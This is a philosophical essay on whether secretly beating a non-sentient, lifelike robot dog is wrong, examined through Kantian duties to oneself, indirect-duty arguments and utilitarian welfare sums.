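# Is It Wrong to Mistreat a Robot That Feels Nothing?

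## The question, a test case and three kinds of moral theory

People sometimes kick robots, beat them, or smash them for fun, which would be cruel if the robots were people or animals. Philosophers disagree about whether such mistreatment can be wrong when the robot feels nothing, and those who think it can be wrong disagree about why. ("Mistreatment" here does not imply that the robot is harmed.) The question reached a wide audience in February 2015, when Boston Dynamics, a robotics company that Google then owned, posted a YouTube video of its new four-legged robot, Spot.

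Spot weighed about 160 pounds and was very hard to knock over. To demonstrate this, the video includes two scenes in which a man kicks the robot hard in the side and it lurches, then recovers its footing. For a moment it seems to cower, though The Independent's *Robot dog* attributed this to projection and to the mechanism that keeps the machine upright. The video had drawn about 20 million views by the time *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots* (Sparrow, 2020) discussed it, and a striking number of commenters had said that they felt sorry for the robot or that the kick was cruel. One Twitter user, quoted in *I saw it on YouTube!* (Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel, 2020), asked what the poor robots had ever done to Boston Dynamics. A Reddit user cited in CNNMoney's *Google wants you to kick this robot puppy* (2015) knew that Spot was not sentient but still expected "a twinge of guilt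 after kicking it". The animal-rights group PETA said in a statement that it would not lose sleep over the incident, but that "most reasonable people find even the idea of such violence inappropriate".

Comments under a video are a poor sample of opinion, and plenty of people saw nothing wrong with the kick. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, told CNN, "The only way it's unethical is if the robot could feel pain." Hot Air's *Is it cruel to kick a robot dog?* (2015) reprinted the remark, along with Sharkey's explanation that people were upset because they read human qualities into objects, more readily the more lifelike the object is. His explanation may well be right, but it leaves open whether pain is the only thing that could make the kick wrong.

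### The private case

The Spot video is a poor test case because the man was demonstrating a product in front of millions of people, so a viewer who disapproves may be disapproving of several things at once. Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, describes a simpler case. A robot dog looks much more like a real dog than Spot does, and it can flinch, cower and cry out as if in pain. A man beats it, growing more and more enraged, and finally "kills" it with a baseball bat. Sparrow finds it hard not to think that the man is doing something reprehensible, even if he owns the robot and bought it for this purpose.

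In Sparrow's version of the case, somebody sees the beating. The private case is a version that nobody sees or ever learns about. An owner who bought a lifelike robot dog in order to beat it does so, alone, until it "dies". The dog feels nothing.

The details of the case are meant to rule out easy answers. The man owns the robot, so he damages nobody else's property. As Sparrow points out in *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?*, an appeal to property would in any case put wrecking a robot on a level with wrecking a car or a bicycle, and it could not explain why people are disturbed by someone who abuses his own robot. The man also bought the dog to beat it, so he is not destroying something that he or anyone else had grown fond of.

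Because the mistreatment is secret, it distresses no witnesses. This removes a reason against it, but only a weak one, since some people will be upset by almost anything, including acts that are plainly right. Appealing to distress may also be circular. Discussing a related case, Sparrow remarks that if the mistreatment were not already wrong, it would be unclear why it should be so upsetting. Distress that depends on a belief that the act is wrong cannot be what makes it wrong.

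The robot's lack of feeling is a stipulation of the case. By Sparrow's account it is true of existing robots, but its purpose here is to keep doubts about machine pain from influencing our judgment unnoticed. Even so, the mistreatment still seems wrong because the dog is lifelike, while hardly anyone is troubled by a man who takes a bat to his old printer in an empty garage.

The case leaves open what sort of man the owner is and how he will treat the next real dog he meets.

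### What three kinds of theory look for

Philosophers call a being a moral patient if someone can wrong it, or if its interests count morally. A moral agent is a being that can be held responsible for its actions, so a baby is a patient but not yet an agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, the test for being a patient is whether the being matters for its own sake. A dog is a moral patient if there is a reason to spare it for its own sake, whereas the only reason to spare a vase may be that its owner would miss it. Many philosophers tie this status to sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain.

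Moral theories are usually sorted into three families. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong because they breach a duty or a right, whatever their results. In the standard example, a surgeon could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one for his organs. Most deontologists would forbid this, even if it saved more than five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) divides such theories into victim-centred ones and agent-centred ones, under which each person must keep his own conduct free of moral taint. The division matters for a robot that feels nothing because only victim-centred theories obviously require a wrong act to have a victim.

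Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its results are. This leaves open what makes results good. A common answer is welfarism, the view that how good results are depends only on how well life goes for beings that have a welfare. The classic utilitarians, including Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, were welfarists who held that pleasure was the only basic good and pain the only basic evil. But consequentialists can reject welfarism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* notes that G. E. Moore counted beauty and knowledge as goods alongside pleasure.

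Virtue ethics judges acts by the character traits they express or by the traits a good person would have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) contrasts the three kinds of theory using the example of a person in need whom somebody obviously ought to help. A utilitarian will point out that helping maximises well-being, a deontologist that it follows a moral rule, such as treating others as one would wish to be treated, and a virtue ethicist that it is charitable or benevolent.

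All three agree about the person in need, so we need a more unusual example to separate them. In the private case, a deontologist will ask what duty the owner has breached and to whom he owed it. A welfarist will ask whether any life goes worse. A virtue ethicist can look at the owner himself, and Sparrow, for one, thinks only a cruel person would take pleasure in such a thing.

In 2010 the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argued that robots met neither the deontological nor the utilitarian criteria for moral consideration. Deontologists in the tradition of Immanuel Kant reserve rights for rational beings. Tom Regan extended them to animals that are "subjects of a life", meaning that they have wants, beliefs and memories and that their welfare matters to them. Utilitarians such as Peter Singer require only sentience, which includes more animals. Coeckelbergh observed that the robots of the time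 were neither conscious nor sentient, and he doubted that any of them were really intelligent. His doubt about intelligence is now dated, but his point about feeling still holds, at least in the private case, where the robot is stipulated to feel nothing.

Coeckelbergh took the result as a reason to look for another basis for moral consideration, and proposed the social relations between people and robots. Someone who agrees with Sharkey would accept the result as correct. The question is whether deontology and utilitarianism are missing something about a man hitting a machine, or are simply right about it.

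### Four claims that cannot all be true

Showing that something is not a moral patient does not show that people may treat it however they like. That would follow only if every wrong act had a victim, which is open to doubt. In *What is it to Wrong Someone?*, Michael Thompson distinguishes wronging someone from doing something wrong. If you kill Sylvia because she is just ahead of you on the waiting list for law school, you break a moral rule, but you also wrong Sylvia in particular, because you owed it to her not to kill her and she had a right against you. If you lie in reply to an unjustly intrusive question, Thompson doubts that you wrong the questioner, who had no business asking, but he still thinks the lie would be shameful. He cites Joseph Raz for the view that it is a strong and implausible claim that every wrong act wrongs someone.

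Harming a being is different from wronging it. To harm a being, as the word is used here, is to leave it worse off than it would otherwise have been. A burglar who copies your diary and never shows it to anyone may wrong you even though you are no worse off. A better candidate who gets the job you wanted harms you but doesn't wrong you.

The puzzle about the private case can now be put as four claims, each of which looks plausible taken singly.

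1. The owner's act is wrong.
2. An act is wrong only if it wrongs or harms someone other than the agent.
3. Nothing can wrong or harm the robot.
4. The act wrongs or harms nobody else.

The four claims cannot all be true. Suppose the act is wrong, as claim 1 says. Then, by claim 2, it must wrong or harm someone or something other than the owner, which means either the robot or some other person or animal. Claim 3 rules out the robot and claim 4 rules out everyone else, so the act has no such victim. By claim 2 it is therefore not wrong, which contradicts claim 1. Any three of the claims can be true together, so giving up any one of them resolves the conflict.

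Ordinary moral experience seems to support claim 2, but it is also the claim philosophers have attacked most often. De Kenessey (2019) observes that most morally wrong actions have a victim, which leaves room for exceptions, and that it is hard to think of obligations that are not owed to some particular person. His tentative examples are giving to charity and recycling. A similar claim, Derek Parfit's formula that "what is bad must be bad for someone", has for decades faced an objection called the nonidentity problem. In one of Parfit's cases, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, a community uses up its natural resources, and people two centuries later live much poorer lives as a result. But a policy of conservation would have changed who met whom and when they had children, so those later people would never have existed. If their lives are worth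 living, depletion has made none of them worse off, yet it still looks wrong.

This gives some support to the idea of a wrong without a victim, but only limited help with the robot. Many consequentialists respond to Parfit's case by adding up well-being no matter whose it is, so that a future with happier people counts as better even though they are different people. This approach still requires someone's well-being to count, and the robot dog has none. A theorist who has given up Parfit's formula in this way may therefore have no objection to how the owner treats it.

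One could also deny claim 2 by holding that the owner breaches a duty to himself, or that the beating makes the world worse in a way that doesn't involve anyone's welfare. The argument from character is another way to deny it, at least in versions that treat cruelty as wrong in itself.

Some defenders of claim 3 regard it as close to obvious. Nyholm (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, reports Müller's view that we can no more wrong a social robot than we can wrong a pencil or a toaster, although we might wrong an owner who is attached to it. Coeckelbergh and others who hold the relational view argue that moral standing depends on how we relate to an entity rather than on what it has inside, so a robot dog might have some. The possibility of robot pain also threatens claim 3, but only by changing the case, since the dog in the private case feels nothing by definition.

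Claim 4 is less secure than it looks. The case excludes any other property owner and any witnesses, but not the possibility that the beating will affect how the man later behaves. The cruel habits argument, which goes back to Kant's explanation of what is wrong with cruelty to animals, is that people who are cruel to robots become more likely to be cruel to people or animals. If that is true, the private beating may lead to harm to others later. Arguments from the meaning of the act can also be used against claim 4, if beating the likeness of a creature insults those it represents. If the meaning is objectionable even though nobody is insulted, the argument is against claim 2 instead.

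The remaining option is to reject claim 1. Someone who finds the other three claims more believable than the feeling of wrongness can keep them and conclude that the man with the bat does nothing wrong, however ugly the scene. They would then need to explain why so many people feel otherwise. Surveys can show how common that reaction is, but not whether it is right.

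## Does any duty forbid it?

A deontologist who condemns the man with the bat has to name a duty the man breaches. The natural first candidate is a duty to the robot itself.

### Duties to the robot

Kant's *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), usually called the *Groundwork*, contains two tests of whether an act is permissible. The first, the formula of humanity, requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means. "Humanity" here means rational nature, the capacity to set ends for oneself and to act on moral principles. I may use a taxi driver as a means of getting home, but I would be using her merely as a means if I had no intention of paying her. Anything that lacks rational nature is a thing, which we may use merely as a means. The robot dog lacks rational nature, so its owner would not wrong the dog by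 using it as a punchbag.

This verdict does not depend on the robot's lack of feeling. Kant thought that real dogs lacked rational nature too, so the formula gives them no more direct protection than it gives the robot.

The second test is the formula of universal law. A maxim is the principle on which someone acts, and we may act only on a maxim that we can at the same time will as a law for everyone. A maxim fails this test if we can't conceive of it as a universal law without contradiction. Suppose a man borrows money on a promise to repay that he knows he can't keep. If everyone short of money did this, nobody would believe such promises and his plan would not work. A maxim also fails if we can conceive of it as a universal law but can't rationally will it. Never helping anyone is such a maxim, because a world in which nobody helps anybody is possible, but a person who may one day need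 help cannot rationally will it.

The owner's maxim is "I will beat my robot when I enjoy it." Unlike the false promise, his plan does not depend on other people's restraint. If everyone with a robot adopted the maxim, shops would go on selling robot dogs, presumably more of them, and each owner would get what he paid for. The owner could also will such a world without any obvious contradiction, because although he may need other people's help some day, he will never need them to spare their robots.

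There are two ways to try to produce a contradiction. The first is to claim that beating robots makes people callous. If it did, people would help each other less in a world where everyone did it, and the owner could not rationally will that. But this argument depends on the claim about callousness, and anyone who believes that claim can object to the beating without using the formula. The second is to dispute the maxim. Perhaps the owner's real principle is "I will take out my rage on whatever is in my power", which covers his children as well as his robot and certainly fails. That may be true of some owners, but a man who would never raise a hand to anything that could feel is acting on the narrower maxim, which passes.

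Regan's theory of rights covers more beings than Kant's, since it protects any "subject of a life", rational or not. The robot dog is not one, because it has no feelings and no welfare. An engineer might say that it has a memory, and perhaps even a goal, such as staying upright, but it makes no difference to the dog whether it stays upright. Regan meant his criterion as a sufficient condition for rights, so he left room for something to qualify on other grounds, but it is hard to see what those would be here.

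Svoboda's *Duties Regarding Nature* describes two attempts by Kantians to widen Kant's own theory. Christine Korsgaard argues that when we treat our own good as important, we also endorse the good of our animal nature, and so the good of any creature that matters to itself. This excludes the robot, as Regan's theory does, because the robot doesn't matter to itself. Allen Wood argues that we should respect the fragments, traces and preconditions of reason in beings that are not fully rational. A robot that plans a path across a room arguably shows a trace of reason, but so does a car's navigation system, and I doubt that Wood would want to protect navigation systems.

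So the robot has no claim on its owner under any of these theories. Deontology could still forbid him to mistreat it if some duties are not owed to the thing one acts on, and Kant explicitly held that some are not.

### Kant on old dogs and crystals

Kant argues in section 16 of the Doctrine of Virtue, the second part of his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), that human beings have duties only to human beings. His reason, as Svoboda explains it, is that a duty to someone is a constraint that comes from that being's will, and only a person we actually encounter can constrain us in this way. Kant thinks people who believe they have duties to animals are confusing a duty *to* a being with a duty *regarding* it. If I promise my neighbour to water her tomatoes, I have a duty to her regarding the tomatoes.

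Kant discusses duties regarding animals in his *Lectures on Ethics*, which survive in students' notes. He says that a dog that has served its master long and faithfully deserves a reward, by analogy with human service, and that when it grows too old to work, the master ought to keep it until it dies. If the master shoots it instead, he breaks no duty to the dog, "for the dog cannot judge", but he damages in himself the humanity that he has a duty to show other people. Kant adds that "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men". He cites Hogarth's engravings *The Stages of Cruelty*, in which a child who pinches an animal's tail grows up to run over a child with his cart and finally commits murder.

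In a short passage on inanimate objects in the same lectures, Kant says destructiveness is immoral because what one person has no use for may still be useful to someone else. He says we need to consider only our neighbour, not the thing itself. This seems to count against the owner, who wrecks a working robot that someone else might have wanted. But it counts just as much against wrecking a working printer, so if waste were the whole objection, it would make no difference that the robot looked like a dog.

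Section 17 of the Doctrine of Virtue is more useful. Kant argues there that cruelty to animals violates a person's duty to himself, because it dulls his sympathy with their suffering and so weakens a natural disposition that helps him act morally toward other people. Kant allows people to kill animals quickly and painlessly and to make them work within their capacities, but he abhors agonising experiments done for mere speculation. He also counts gratitude to an old horse or dog as a duty to oneself. He extends the argument to things that feel nothing. A propensity to destroy beautiful inanimate things, such as crystals and plants, violates a person's duty to himself because it weakens his disposition to love something apart from its usefulness.

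Guyer (1991), in *Kant on Duties Regarding Nature*, points out that Kant's view changed considerably after the lectures. Kant now says we should spare inanimate things because they are beautiful rather than useful, and that we owe this duty to ourselves rather than to our neighbours. Both changes matter for the private case, where the owner by stipulation has no neighbour to consider but can still have duties to himself.

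It is unclear whether Kant's point about crystals extends to a robot dog. All of his examples come from nature, and Timmermann (2005), in *When the Tail Wags the Dog*, finds it curious that Kant never mentions an artefact that we might have a duty not to destroy. He wonders whether Kant thought that destroying artefacts did the destroyer no psychological harm, or whether natural things were simply his favourite examples of beauty. If Kant did think it did no harm, he was not considering artefacts that cower. Kant also wants to preserve our disposition to love things apart from their use, but a robot dog is a product made to please its buyer, so smashing one does not obviously interfere with anyone's ability to admire a crystal.

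### Damage to others, damage to oneself

Most commentators have understood Kant as predicting how people will behave. On this reading, which Svoboda finds in Peter Singer, Regan and others, cruelty to animals is wrong only because it makes us more likely to fail in our duties to people. A defender of this reading would argue that the owner's act puts other people at risk, and so would reject claim 4, that the act wrongs or harms nobody else. There is little direct evidence that mistreating robots has this effect, as a later section explains.

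Even with good evidence, the causal reading would face a problem that Wood has raised and Timmermann reports. Suppose that torturing animals made people kinder to one another, perhaps by venting their aggression. Kant's argument would then seem to make it a duty to torture puppies. Timmermann thinks Kant had the psychology right, but the supposition is less far-fetched with robots. If a man says that he beats the robot so as not to beat his wife, and his claim is true, the causal reading gives him a reason to continue.

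Losing one's sympathy also need not lead to treating people badly. Svoboda points to a man in the *Groundwork* who is cold by temperament to the sufferings of others but helps them from duty, and whom Kant rates very highly. An owner who had lost all his sympathy by mistreating his robot might still keep his promises and give to charity.

Svoboda thinks the causal reading misses what section 17 is about. He argues, largely by elimination, that the duty to oneself in question is the duty to increase one's own moral perfection. Kant's other duties to oneself forbid such things as suicide, drunkenness, lying, avarice and servility, or require one to develop one's talents, and a man can be cruel to animals without failing in any of them. The duty of moral perfection is what Kant calls an imperfect duty, which prescribes an aim but leaves us some choice about how to pursue it. Someone who decides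 not to volunteer at an animal shelter has missed an opportunity to become better but has done nothing wrong. Someone who tortures animals for fun does wrong, because he weakens dispositions he ought to strengthen.

On this account, if the beating makes the owner less benevolent, he has breached a duty even if he spends the rest of his life on an uninhabited island and nobody else ever suffers. Svoboda complains that the traditional reading cannot explain what is wrong with cruelty itself, but his own explanation also depends on what cruelty does to the person who commits it. His explanation therefore has trouble with an owner who is already as callous as he will ever be, because the beating cannot make him any less benevolent.

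To condemn that owner, one would have to say that the act is degrading in itself, whatever it leads to. Kant offers some support for this. In later lectures that Svoboda quotes, he says that any action by which we torment animals is "demeaning to ourselves", without saying that it is demeaning only if we get worse. Heike Baranzke's *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant* also interprets section 17 by its context, and notes that it is the only text on the ethics of animals that Kant himself authorised. The section comes at the end of his discussion of perfect duties to oneself, which rule out particular acts rather than merely setting an aim.

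Kant treats lying as a breach of duty to oneself, whether or not the lie corrupts the liar. Timmermann observes that truthfulness usually requires another person to be truthful to, yet Kant considers it primarily a duty to oneself. Timmermann suggests that treating animals decently could likewise be a duty to oneself rather than to the animal, even though it requires an animal to be there.

If that is right, claim 2 is false, since an act could be wrong without wronging or harming anyone except perhaps the agent.

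### From the dog to the robot

Coeckelbergh has suggested treating robots as "Kantian dogs". We would set aside whether the robot has any moral standing of its own, as Kant did with the dog, and ask whether facts about the people involved are reason enough to spare it. On Kant's argument, shooting the dog is wrong because of what it shows about us and may do to us, whatever the dog's own standing. Coeckelbergh thinks that anyone who accepts this argument for dogs must, to be consistent, accept it for robots.

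Coeckelbergh lists several conditions under which a robot would acquire this indirect standing. Most do not apply to the private case, since the owner is not attached to the robot or collaborating with it, and nobody is in doubt about whether it can feel. The remaining condition is that other people would regard someone who treated a robot this way as a bad person. It applies even though nobody sees the owner, because it concerns what people *would* think, and many would think badly of him. But people also used to think badly of left-handedness, so we still need to know whether they would be right about the owner.

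I am not convinced by the argument from consistency either. In the *Lectures on Ethics* Kant says that we have these duties where the acts of animals are analogous to human acts "and spring from the same principles". An old dog's loyalty resembles a servant's, and Kant seems to think that the resemblance goes deeper than the behaviour. The robot's whimper resembles a dog's, but no pain or fear produces it. Section 17 raises the same difficulty, because Kant says there that cruelty dulls our shared feeling of the animals' *suffering*, and the robot has none to share. All of his examples of cruelty involve real and unnecessary harm.

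This is a serious obstacle to the view that the beating is degrading in itself. If cruelty demeans us because it is a willingness to inflict suffering, then the owner, who knows he is inflicting none, has not demeaned himself in that way. A Kantian could correctly reply that wantonly destroying crystals is contrary to duty even though they do not suffer, so the absence of suffering does not by itself exempt the robot from section 17. But the objection to smashing crystals is different from the objection to cruelty, and the Kantian would still have to show that the owner's pleasure in beating a likeness is objectionable in one of these ways or in a third way that Kant did not describe.

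In *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, Flattery avoids the difficulty by relying on how robots appear rather than on what they are. He considers "sentient-like" robots, which look and behave like sentient beings, and reconstructs the argument as follows:

1. When we regularly treat sentient-like robots badly, this raises the odds that we will mistreat people.
2. We have a duty not to do what raises those odds.
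3. We therefore have a duty not to treat robots of this kind badly.

Treating a robot "badly" means treating it in a way that would be wrong if it had moral status. Flattery assumes the second premise without argument, and takes the duty in it to be one that other considerations can outweigh. The first premise is a claim about cause and effect. He argues that when a robot flinches or cries out, it triggers the same moral reactions in us that a person or an animal would. If we keep suppressing those reactions, they weaken, and we need them in our dealings with people because we don't have time to deliberate about every situation.

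David Levy and others object that animals suffer and robots don't, so an argument about animals cannot carry over to robots. Flattery replies that Kant did not base his conclusion on animals' suffering. Kant accepted that animals were sentient and still denied that we had duties to them. His argument rests on how mistreating animals affects us, and Flattery thinks we respond to the appearance of sentience in both animals and robots.

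Paula Sweeney has a better objection. We believe that a dog yelps because it is in pain and that a robot does not, so a habit of hitting things we believe to be unfeeling may have no effect on how we treat things we believe can feel. Flattery answers that our moral reactions are not very sensitive to our beliefs. He cites workshops run by the robot ethicist Kate Darling, in which people played with robot baby dinosaurs for about forty-five minutes and then refused to destroy them, although they did not believe the dinosaurs could feel anything.

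This answers only part of the objection. The workshops suggest that we have the reaction despite what we believe, but they do not show that overriding it with a robot weakens it with a dog. Kant would have expected this, since he reports that butchers and doctors in England could not sit on juries because the sight of death had hardened them. But surgeons learn to override a strong reluctance to cut into people, and nobody thinks this makes them more likely to attack people. What we believe about a situation may well determine which habits we form in it.

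Flattery considers an objection drawn from Sparrow's work on sex robots, that abusing a robot can encourage the abuse of real people only if it *represents* that abuse. If so, hitting a robot could not encourage its owner to hit real dogs if he never thought of dogs while doing it. Flattery replies that either we represent real victims without being aware of it, and the objection is harmless, or we don't, and Sparrow's principle is false because we have moral reactions to robots anyway. The second half of this reply seems too quick to me, because Sparrow's principle concerns what people go on to do, and a moral reaction during the beating is not evidence about that.

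Flattery also concedes that he knows of no study showing that people who mistreat robots become more likely to mistreat humans, although he thinks research on cruelty to animals is suggestive. Last, he considers an objection from David Gunkel and from Coeckelbergh's earlier work that this sort of argument is really about us and uses the robot as a tool for our own moral improvement. Flattery has a good reply. The argument assumes that the robot has no moral status, so there is nobody to exploit.

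Even if all of these replies succeed, the argument supports only a fairly weak verdict on the private case. Its first premise concerns people who *regularly* treat robots badly, and by "we" Flattery means most of us, while the owner is one man who beats one robot to "death". The second premise does not forbid everything that makes us more likely to treat people badly. Flattery mentions drinking more than a glass or two and doing a stressful job such as policing, neither of which he wants to ban, so the owner's reason not to beat the robot may be no stronger than his reason not to have a third pint.

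The owner might also be able to make up for the effect of beating robots on his sympathies. Timmermann compares an indirect duty to the duty to write someone a cheque. If I owe you money and can pay only by cheque, I must write one, but writing cheques is not morally good in itself, and if I have cash I can give you that instead. Sparing the robot would likewise be good only as a means of keeping the owner's sympathies in good order. If he could do that some other way while continuing to beat robots, this argument would give him no reason to stop.

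The argument also counts against the robot's makers. If the danger comes from a machine that whimpers convincingly, the simplest precaution is not to build it. Flattery concludes that anyone who accepts the argument should want designers to minimise the appearance of sentience, other things being equal.

### Whether anyone can owe a duty to himself

The owner can breach a duty to himself only if such duties exist. Jens Timmermann, in *Kantian Duties to the Self Explained and Defended*, says that a duty to the self must essentially involve the agent alone. A duty can concern me and still be one I owe to someone else. If I promise my mother that I will give up smoking, I owe it to her, not to myself, to quit.

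Many philosophers have thought that the idea of a duty to oneself makes no sense. If you owe me ten pounds, I can release you from the debt. If I owed something to myself, I could release myself whenever I liked. But a duty that I can cancel whenever I like does not bind me, so it is not a duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* calls this the paradox of self-release and divides the responses to it into three. Some philosophers deny that we have duties to ourselves, some hold that we have them but cannot waive them, and some hold that we have them and can waive them.

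Kant raised this problem himself in the Doctrine of Virtue. He answers that we can regard the same human being in two ways, as a creature of nature with desires and as a free being capable of obligation. On this view, the owner's duty to himself is a duty to the humanity in his own person, and he cannot waive it just because he feels like hitting something. Kant also argues that without duties to oneself there would be no duties at all, since other people can bind me only through a law that my own reason gives me. This second argument is less persuasive, because although it may explain why I have to repay a loan from you, it does not follow that I owe the money to myself.

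A duty to oneself can forbid beating a robot in private only if one cannot waive that duty. The owner bought the robot in order to beat it, so if he could release himself from such a duty, he has presumably done so. A philosopher who thinks we can waive duties to ourselves, as a creditor can forgive a debt, therefore cannot object that he is violating one.

Kant's own view of what these unwaivable duties require is not encouraging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant on What We Owe to Ourselves* lists kindness to animals and love of nature among them, but also not begging, not accepting favours and not falling into poverty. Kant also thought that two men who had sex with each other wronged the humanity in their own persons, even though both were willing. The entry notes that many of his arguments for these duties appeal to what is natural rather than to his requirement that we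 respect people's free choices.

The case against the robot's owner has the same form. He does something in private that affects nobody else, many people find it repellent, and the complaint is that he has degraded himself. The similarity doesn't show that the complaint is mistaken, but it does mean that we shouldn't accept it merely because the act is repellent. A Kantian therefore has to explain what is degrading about the act. The obvious suggestion is that the owner enjoys the appearance of agony, which is close to an argument about vice.

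### A machine that reasons but does not feel

Although Kant usually wrote about human beings, his formula of humanity protects any rational being. He allowed that some rational beings might not be human, and the formula doesn't require them to have feelings. Flattery notes that Kant based our moral status on our rational autonomy, not our sentience. On Kant's view, then, we would have duties to the robot dog if it could choose its own ends and hold itself to moral principles, even if it felt nothing, but not if we only gave it the capacity for pain.

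John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim have argued that we could have duties to autonomous machines because they would be rational agents, even if a blow didn't hurt them. Such a machine would have purposes of its own, and someone who smashed it for fun would be treating it as a mere thing. We could also wrong it by lying to it or coercing it.

It is less clear how much rationality a machine would need. Timmermann imagines animals that have only theoretical reason. They can think, but they cannot use their thinking to decide what to do. He asks whether it would be permissible to treat them as mere means, and whether a being really needs full practical autonomy to count. A machine that was very good at finding the best way to reach a goal, but could not consider whether the goal was worth pursuing, would raise much the same question. For Kant the answer depends on freedom, and he did not think theoretical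 reasoning could establish even that *we* are free, so it is hard to see what test a machine could pass.

If one did qualify, claim 3 would be false of it. The owner could wrong that robot without causing it any pain.

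## Does it make the world worse if nobody suffers?

A Kantian might owe something to a machine that could reason but not feel, but a utilitarian would not. For a utilitarian, whether it is wrong to beat a robot in private depends on whether the beating makes any life go worse.

### Why the capacity to suffer matters

In a 1789 footnote about how people treat animals, Jeremy Bentham dismissed whether animals can reason or talk and asked instead, "Can they suffer?" Coeckelbergh (2013), in *The Moral Standing of Machines*, traces Peter Singer's criterion of moral standing back to Bentham. Singer defends it by arguing that a being must be able to suffer or enjoy things to have interests at all. A schoolboy who kicks a stone along the road doesn't act against its interests, because nothing he does can affect its welfare. But a mouse has an interest in not being kicked along the road, because it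 would suffer.

On this view, a being that cannot suffer does not count morally at all, however clever or beautiful it is. Among beings that can suffer, some may count more than others, depending on how much they stand to suffer.

Like the stone, the robot dog feels no pain when struck, though its sensors register the blow and its software produces a yelp. G. E. Moore thought that much besides pleasure and pain mattered, but he agreed with the utilitarians that pain "of which there was no consciousness, would be no evil at all" (*Principia Ethica*, 1903, chapter 6, "The Ideal").

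Coeckelbergh asks how we know that suffering is the property that matters, since we have no "Book of Values" to look it up in. A utilitarian can answer that suffering is a way for things to go badly *for* a being, whereas having a metal body is not. This is a good reason to give moral weight to everything that suffers, but a weaker reason to give it to nothing else, because things might go badly for a being without making it suffer.

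### Adding up the private case

J. J. C. Smart, in the first half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), defends act-utilitarianism, which judges each act by its own effect on total welfare. To apply this to the private case, we add up three changes:

*change in total welfare = change for the robot + change for everyone else + change for the owner*

The robot's term is zero because it has no welfare to change. The term for everyone else is also zero, provided that the beating doesn't affect how the man later treats people and animals. The owner may be enjoying himself even though he is in a rage. Smart borrows Gilbert Ryle's suggestion that to enjoy yourself is to do what you want to do and not want to do anything else. By that definition, a man who bought a robot dog to beat it, and who is now beating it with no thought of anything else, seems to be enjoying himself.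 So his term is positive, and the beating makes the world slightly better.

Act-utilitarians think that we ought to do whatever has the best results. This can imply that the owner ought to beat the robot, which is a worse problem for them than failing to condemn him. Suppose he has a free hour, and that beating the robot would give him ten units of enjoyment and reading a detective novel six. If those are his only options, he ought to beat the robot, and it would be wrong to read the novel. If he could also visit a lonely neighbour, and the visit would be worth fifteen units to the two of them, beating the robot and reading the novel would both be wrong, because the visit would have better results. In both cases, the more he enjoys the beating, the stronger the case for it.

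Utilitarians usually answer complaints about low pleasures by pointing to their effects. Bentham thought the children's game of push-pin was as good as poetry if it gave as much pleasure, but his followers can still recommend poetry because it is more "fecund", meaning that it leads to further pleasures. Smart adds that push-pin becomes boring and that too much drink ruins your health. Beating robot dogs is probably a poor pleasure by this standard too, since each dog is expensive and doesn't last. But fireworks are also expensive and don't last, so this is hardly what troubles people about the man with the bat.

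Ranking pleasures by quality, as Mill did, doesn't help much either. Smart roughly compares Mill's theory to a product, *x* × *y* × *z*, where *x* is pleasantness and *y* and *z* are other qualities of the experience. The product for a crude pleasure is small but still positive.

### If welfare is more than pleasure

On a preference account of welfare, someone's life goes well to the extent that he gets what he wants. The owner wants to beat the robot dog and does, so his life goes better in that respect. Smart remarks that a stone has no unsatisfied desires only because it has no desires, and the same seems true of the robot. If a theorist counted every built-in goal as a desire, he could say that the bat frustrates the robot's desire to stay upright, but he would also have to say that an open window frustrates a thermostat's desire to keep the room warm.

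A preference account can produce a negative total in another way. Many people would rather that nobody beat lifelike robots, and an event can frustrate a preference without its holder finding out. If all these preferences count, the secret beating makes many strangers very slightly worse off, and claim 4, that the act wrongs or harms nobody else, is false. But by the same reasoning, whatever a couple does in bed harms everyone who would rather they didn't do it. A preference theorist can avoid this result by counting only people's preferences about their own lives, but then the strangers' objections to the beating don't count either.

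Objective-list accounts look more promising. They hold that some things are good for a person whether or not he wants or enjoys them. Knowledge is the usual example, but a list can also include moral virtue. If virtue makes a life go better and vice makes it go worse, the beating may leave the owner worse off however much he enjoys it, and a welfarist can condemn it for that reason.

This verdict has two weaknesses. It makes the beating wrong in much the same way as the owner letting his own teeth rot, which is not what most people mean when they call the beating cruel. It also assumes that the beating is vicious, which the list cannot establish.

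Hurka (2019), in *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good*, discusses intermediate theories, defended by Parfit, Susan Wolf and Shelly Kagan, that equate a person's good with a whole combining something subjective, such as pleasure, with something objective, such as knowledge. If only the enjoyment of something worthwhile is good for us, and beating a robot isn't worthwhile, the owner gains nothing, but it doesn't follow that the owner loses anything. *No, it isn't*, the reply to Stephen Law's 2007 paper "Evil Pleasure Is Good For You!", argues that we can accept that virtuous pleasures are good without saying that evil ones are good for us. That would remove the owner's ten units from the sum, but we would need a further argument to replace them with a negative number.

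### The deluded sadist

Smart considers a very similar case without robots, a universe whose only sentient being falsely believes that there are others in "exquisite torment" and is delighted by the thought. The sadist is happy, and since nobody else exists, Smart asks, "what harm can he do?" He prefers this universe to one with no sentient beings, and to one whose only inhabitant has the same false belief but grieves over it.

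If Smart is right about the sadist, the owner should be an easier case. The sadist thinks his victims are real and is glad they are in pain, whereas the owner knows the dog feels nothing. The owner does swing a bat, while the sadist only has a belief and a feeling, but to an act-utilitarian the swing matters only through its effects on welfare, and those are the same as before.

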